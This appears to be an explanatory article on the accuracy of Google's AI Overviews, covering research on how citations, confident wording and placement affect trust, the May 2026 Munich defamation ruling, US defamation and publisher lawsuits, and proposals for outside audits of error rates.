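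The evidence is mixed on whether the people most exposed to errors in overviews are also more likely to check the sources. Jarboe (2026), in *AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers*, cites figures from the research company GWI showing that 50% of daily overview users click sources, compared with 14% of occasional users. But in Agarwal and Sen's recordings, people who had said they were comfortable with AI tools clicked less than the others when Google showed an overview.

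### What makes an answer believable?

The experiments on trust tested features found in AI Overviews, such as links, a confident tone and a place at the top of the page, but none used real overviews.

#### Links

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one, and others saw five. For some of the people who saw citations, the researchers replaced the real links with links from other people's questions.

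People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. The researchers found the relevant links by searching Google for the finished answers, so even those links had played no part in producing them. Because links can raise trust even when the answer wasn't based on them, it is more worrying that so many overviews contain claims their links don't support.

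People checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and even hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust, because they may have checked answers they already doubted.

#### Confident wording

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon described a related experiment to Ortiz. Participants saw a trivia question and only the opening words of a response, then chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. Nearly 90% relied on the response when its opening expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look up the answer when the opening expressed doubt.

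This suggests that wording could prompt far more checking than links do. But hedging helps only if it appears mainly on doubtful answers, since people would soon learn to ignore a "possibly" on every answer. Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Ortiz that such selective hedging is hard because a model can estimate how likely each next word is, but a likely word isn't necessarily true.

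#### Following a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

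In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its wrong advice 80% of the time and its right advice 93% of the time.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
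| Chatbot gives the right answer | 71% |
| Chatbot gives a wrong answer | 32% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and immediately told them whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. People who use Google rarely get that kind of feedback, so someone who gets the wrong year for a museum may never find out.

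Accepting the chatbot's answers can still be reasonable on average. If the chatbot had been right 91% of the time, as Oumi found for overviews, the rates in the table imply that people would have solved about 67% of the puzzles with it, compared with 46% on their own. Accepting answers hurts people in the minority of cases where the answer is wrong, and they have little warning of which cases those are.

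#### A summary at the top of the page

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports the experiment closest to a Google search. Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 Americans an imitation results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone with the same topic saw the same twelve results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most also saw a summary labelled "AI Overview", which GPT-4o had written to stress only benefits or only harms.

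The summaries changed people's attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, although they contained only information already in the results. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by about a third of a point. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries about harms changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle.

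The effects were small, and the researchers measured them right after a single viewing. Participants couldn't click on anything, so they couldn't check the summaries, which were deliberately one-sided. The experiment shows that a summary can outweigh a balanced set of links beneath it, but real overviews may have a weaker effect.

### How often does a wrong overview mislead someone?

None of the studies cited here traces a wrong AI Overview to a false belief or a bad decision in someone's daily life. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery note that their audit of trending searches didn't measure "whether errors propagate into belief". The alleged 49ers fraud comes close to such a case, but it's unclear how many of the women saw an overview.

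Taking 80% of the estimated 22 million wrong answers an hour would not reliably give the number of people misled. Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to ask for help with a puzzle designed to fool them, whereas many people who get an overview may not even read it.

Researchers could adapt Agarwal and Sen's method to test whether wrong overviews mislead people. They could record the overviews that people see, identify the wrong ones and later ask the same people about those facts. A second group, with overviews hidden, would show how many people get the facts wrong anyway. Researchers wouldn't need to plant false answers, because Google's overviews already contain enough errors.

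### Who should do the checking?

Google's warning to "double-check responses" appears below the overview, where many people may never see it. Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews* found that the median reader scrolled through only 30% of an overview. That figure is rough because the study recorded 70 people, according to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*. None of the studies here tested whether the warning changes what people do, but the click data suggests that few people open the sources to check an answer.

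Toubia thinks that part of the problem lies with users, since companies already tell them that the models make mistakes. He told Ortiz that there is "a dose of wishful thinking" in how people use these tools. They accept that one answer in ten is wrong but assume that theirs is right.

The data scientist David Bader put the responsibility on Google. He argued that Google implicitly tells people to trust an answer by placing it first, and that a small disclaimer doesn't excuse the errors. Sap also called showing overviews above the links a "huge liability" and suggested that a separate tab would be slightly better.

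The evidence favours Bader's view of the placement. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews at the top of the page nearly halved clicks, while those lower down had no effect. Google chose the positions, so the searches with overviews at the top may have differed from the others in other ways. But placement also had some effect on the imitation results pages, where the researchers assigned it at random.

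People could check more, as Toubia says, but they can't realistically check everything. By the earlier estimate, an average user sees about 72 overviews a month, six of them wrong. Checking them all at a minute each would take over an hour, and the links often wouldn't settle whether an answer was right. It makes more sense to check the answers that could cost money or affect someone's health. Agnoli and colleagues recommend teaching people how to use overviews, but they also want Google to hold overviews to at least its own standards for ranking health pages. Users can't do all the checking themselves, because in that audit high-risk health questions were the most likely to get no links.

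## Who is responsible for a wrong answer, and what has Google changed?

The Times wrote that Google had moved from curator to publisher, a difference that matters in law. Someone wrongly accused in an overview can sue Google directly if the overview is Google's own statement, but may have to pursue other people if it only points to what they have written. In May 2026, a court in Munich took the view that an overview is Google's own statement. American courts haven't settled the question, but at least two defamation suits in the US concern AI Overviews.

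### The Munich ruling

The case began with two searches in January 2026 for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggests that word to people who type the shop's name. The AI Overviews for both searches opened with "Yes". According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), one overview described the business as known for dubious practices, and the other reported signs of scams.

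Between them, the overviews included claims that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, kept demanding money from people who had already paid, and often changed its name to avoid being traced. One described bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never happened. Both linked the publisher to other companies it had no connection with. The first source they listed was a law firm's warning about someone else.

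On February 2, lawyers for the publisher and a subsidiary emailed Google. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On February 24, Google asked for more information. By the April hearing, Google was showing different overviews, including one that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

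#### Whose words were they?

Google argued that it was only a search engine, automatically displaying other people's information without adopting it. Under a 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, search engines have to act only when someone alerts them to a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google said the publisher's complaint hadn't shown one.

The Munich court decided that this leniency didn't apply because Google's AI had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and under its own headings, with advice on what customers should do. Google also controls the AI and its algorithms. Most important to the court, none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies. The overviews had added that connection, so it couldn't be someone else's statement.

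In Oumi's terms, that claim was ungrounded, and its lack of support was one reason for the Munich decision on who was responsible. The decision also relied on points about wording and structure that would apply to almost any overview, so an overview that accurately summarised a false web page might still count as Google's own statement.

The court's strongest argument seems to be that Google's approach would leave nobody responsible for a damaging falsehood that took some research to disprove. Google would have to act only on obvious violations, and the publisher couldn't sue the websites behind the overview because they had never made the accusation.

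Google's lawyers replied that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a false statement isn't acceptable just because a reader could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since some people read only the front page. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

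#### What did the court order?

The court issued an interim injunction, a provisional order that doesn't finally settle the dispute. It bars Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers hadn't asked for damages, but Google has to pay 80% of the court costs.

Replacing the text wasn't enough to avoid the order. Google hadn't given a binding promise not to repeat the claims, and the court thought the company's algorithms might produce them again. The court also refused to limit the order to Germany.

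The publishers lost on two points. They objected to a claim that they worked with a debt collector. The court didn't consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't disproved it. They also wanted the court to ban a statement that didn't appear in either overview.

The judgment doesn't establish that every other accusation was false. Google had to show that seriously damaging claims of fact, such as the claim that customers' letters were ignored, were true. It relied on bad reviews, which the court didn't accept as proof. The evidence about the other companies was stronger, because the publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection to them and Google offered nothing substantial against it.

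The judgment is dated May 28, though some news reports, including Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026), date the ruling to June 12. In a statement added to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) on June 16, Google said the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal. The Decoder (2026) notes that Google also repeated an argument the court had already rejected, that people can "dig deeper and verify".

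#### A different view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin came close to the opposite view when it rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search summaries. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, explains that the Berlin court saw the operator as providing only the technical framework and thought users understand that the summaries come from other people's websites.

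The two rulings don't directly conflict, because they apply different laws. One concerns whether a summary is a company's commercial communication, and the other whether it defames someone. Still, the Berlin court's description fits a well-supported overview much better than it fits the overview in the Munich case, where the linked pages didn't contain the central accusation.

Grünecker finds the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that making operators liable for every generated answer could lead them to suppress too much. That concern is reasonable, because overviews about a company's real misconduct can protect customers, and Google might find it easier to remove them than to defend them.

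The Munich judgment leaves room for a compromise. The court was willing to consider that Google's duty to check might begin only when someone complains, as happened in this case. It refused to limit that duty to obvious violations, because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the websites. HallOumi++ made roughly this comparison for 4,876 claims. An automatic check would produce some false alarms, but a person could review the few overviews that draw complaints.

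### Lawsuits in the United States

James Keene's case has gone furthest on the disclaimer question. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised the story of Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In the series, Keene's character enters a prison to get a confession from a suspected serial killer, so Google's AI may have confused the two men.

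Google's main defence is that overviews don't state facts. In a January 2026 brief, reported in Mealey's *Google* (2026), it argued that ordinary users wouldn't take overviews as factual because of the accompanying disclaimers. It also called overviews starting points for research. In September, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead, noting that the two sides disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared.

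The defence is hard to reconcile with Google's public claim that the vast majority of overviews provide accurate information, which makes sense only if overviews state facts. The evidence that people rarely check AI answers also counts against the defence.

Keene's case is also difficult to prove. As a limited public figure, he must show "actual malice", meaning that Google knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It's hard to say what a company knows about a sentence its software has just written. As evidence that Google knew, Keene says he complained to the company several times from May 2025 and that it privately apologised for an unknown AI error.

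His amended complaint of October 14, 2026 lists newer overviews. One from June 2026 allegedly still described him as serving life without parole, and one from September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". If these are genuine, they suggest that correcting one answer doesn't reliably prevent another error. Bot Mutiny notes that the complaint gives the minimum claim as $2.5 million in one place and apparently $250 million in another, without explaining the difference.

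The other case concerns Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. As in Munich, a false AI answer followed a damaging autocomplete suggestion. PPC Land reports that Google suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" when no such lawsuit existed. The AI answer then claimed that the state's attorney general had sued solar lending companies including Wolf River.

Wolf River said that it lost $24.7 million in 2024 because of the false statements. Google tried to move the case to federal court, which large companies often prefer, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had asked too late and sent the case back to Minnesota's courts, without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone.

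#### The Starbuck case

News coverage sometimes groups these suits with one by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, but that case concerns Google's chatbots. In July, a Delaware judge denied Google's motion to dismiss it (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google had argued that Starbuck hadn't shown who received the false statements, and hadn't shown actual malice or damage. For the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't have to decide the point.

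Starbuck got his figure for how many people saw the statements, 2,843,917, from Google's own AI. Google replied that the figure was unreliable. The company is probably right, since a chatbot has no obvious way to count its users, but the reply is awkward because Google had to call its own AI's answer unreliable.

A US law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer, discusses why it doesn't protect text that an AI generates. If courts agree, American law will treat AI-written text much as the Munich court did, as the company's own. American cases would still be harder to win because they require proof of fault, which the publishers in Germany didn't need to get their injunction.

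Defamation law can deal with only a small share of wrong answers. The error has to damage a particular person or company, who must then find out about it and be able to afford a lawyer. Nobody can sue for defamation because an overview gave the wrong year for the Bob Marley museum. Someone who follows bad advice about a drug can't sue for defamation either, although they might have other legal claims.

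### Which cases are about publishers?

Many of the best-known proceedings over AI Overviews concern whether Google can use publishers' work to write answers that keep readers from visiting the publishers' sites. A publisher could win such a case even if every overview were correct.

Google has mostly been winning these cases in the United States. A federal judge dismissed an antitrust suit by the Helena World Chronicle, a local newspaper company, in April 2026. Around the end of September, Judge Amit Mehta ruled for Google in suits by Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that Mehta found their claims rested on an "expectation" about how Google would behave rather than an agreement with it.

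In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and requiring Google to attribute content properly in AI results.

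The British proposal is somewhat relevant to grounding, because better attribution could help readers check an answer. An opt-out could have the opposite effect, because Google might rely more on social media and company websites if newspapers and medical publishers withdrew their pages. Neither regulator was setting a limit on how often an overview may be wrong.

### What has Google changed?

Google has changed AI Overviews several times since the first round of Oumi's test:

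| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Google withdrew overviews for some searches about liver tests |
| January 27, 2026 | Google announced Gemini 3 as the default model |
| May 2026 | Google launched Gemini 3.5 and clarified that its spam policy covers AI responses |
| July 2026 | Google described AI Overviews and AI Mode as one search experience |
| By October 2026 | Google released its first Gemini 4 models |
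| November 2026 | Google published a page on how it chooses links and checks responses |

The liver-test answers are the clearest example of Google removing overviews after press criticism. The Guardian found that they gave normal ranges for blood tests without allowing for factors such as the patient's age or sex, so someone with serious liver disease could think they were healthy. Three months before the Times published its test, Google removed the overviews for the exact searches the Guardian had reported, but slightly different wordings still produced them.

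None of the later changes can safely be credited to the Times. New Gemini models would have arrived anyway, and the spam policy deals with manipulation, which Oumi didn't test. The November page is the closest match because it covers links and factual accuracy, but the October audits, the lawsuits and the regulators could also have prompted it.

Google has also left its main protection for readers, a short warning below the answer, largely unchanged. The warning's position could matter in court as well as to readers. The Munich judges wrote that the overviews contained no hint that they were unreliable. In describing the page, the judges mentioned an information box behind a three-dot icon but no warning about mistakes.

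The most noticeable change for users is that overviews have become much more common. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's confidence in their quality has risen sharply in a year or whether Google now requires less confidence before showing one.

### Would outside audits help?

Google still doesn't appear to have published comprehensive accuracy data for AI Overviews, and Oumi and the Times don't appear to have run a third round, so the 91% remains the best-known figure.

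One proposal is for Google to publish error rates by topic. These would be much more useful than a single average, since a reader with a question about medication gains little from knowing how accurate overviews are on sports. Measuring them wouldn't be especially expensive. If about 9% of answers on a topic are wrong, grading around 790 of them gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points. Twenty topics would take fewer than 16,000 answers, though measuring rare but dangerous errors would take more.

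But Google would have a conflict of interest if it chose the questions and decided what counted as an error. It could report only clear contradictions and leave out missing warnings, which were a large part of the problem that the October health audit found. Outsiders would need to draw the sample from real searches and publish their grading rules.

Another proposal is to give researchers controlled access to AI Overviews so they can see the text that Gemini received, repeat a search many times, and compare the same question with and without an overview. This would answer most of the questions that Oumi's test left open, including whether an unsupported claim came from a page that Google read but didn't link to. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest search engines to study risks to society.

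This kind of access has risks. Search logs can reveal people's illnesses and debts, and details of how Google selects sources would help people who want to manipulate that selection. Google could reduce both risks by letting researchers work on its own systems and removing searches that identify someone. Neither risk would prevent Google from publishing a simple error rate.
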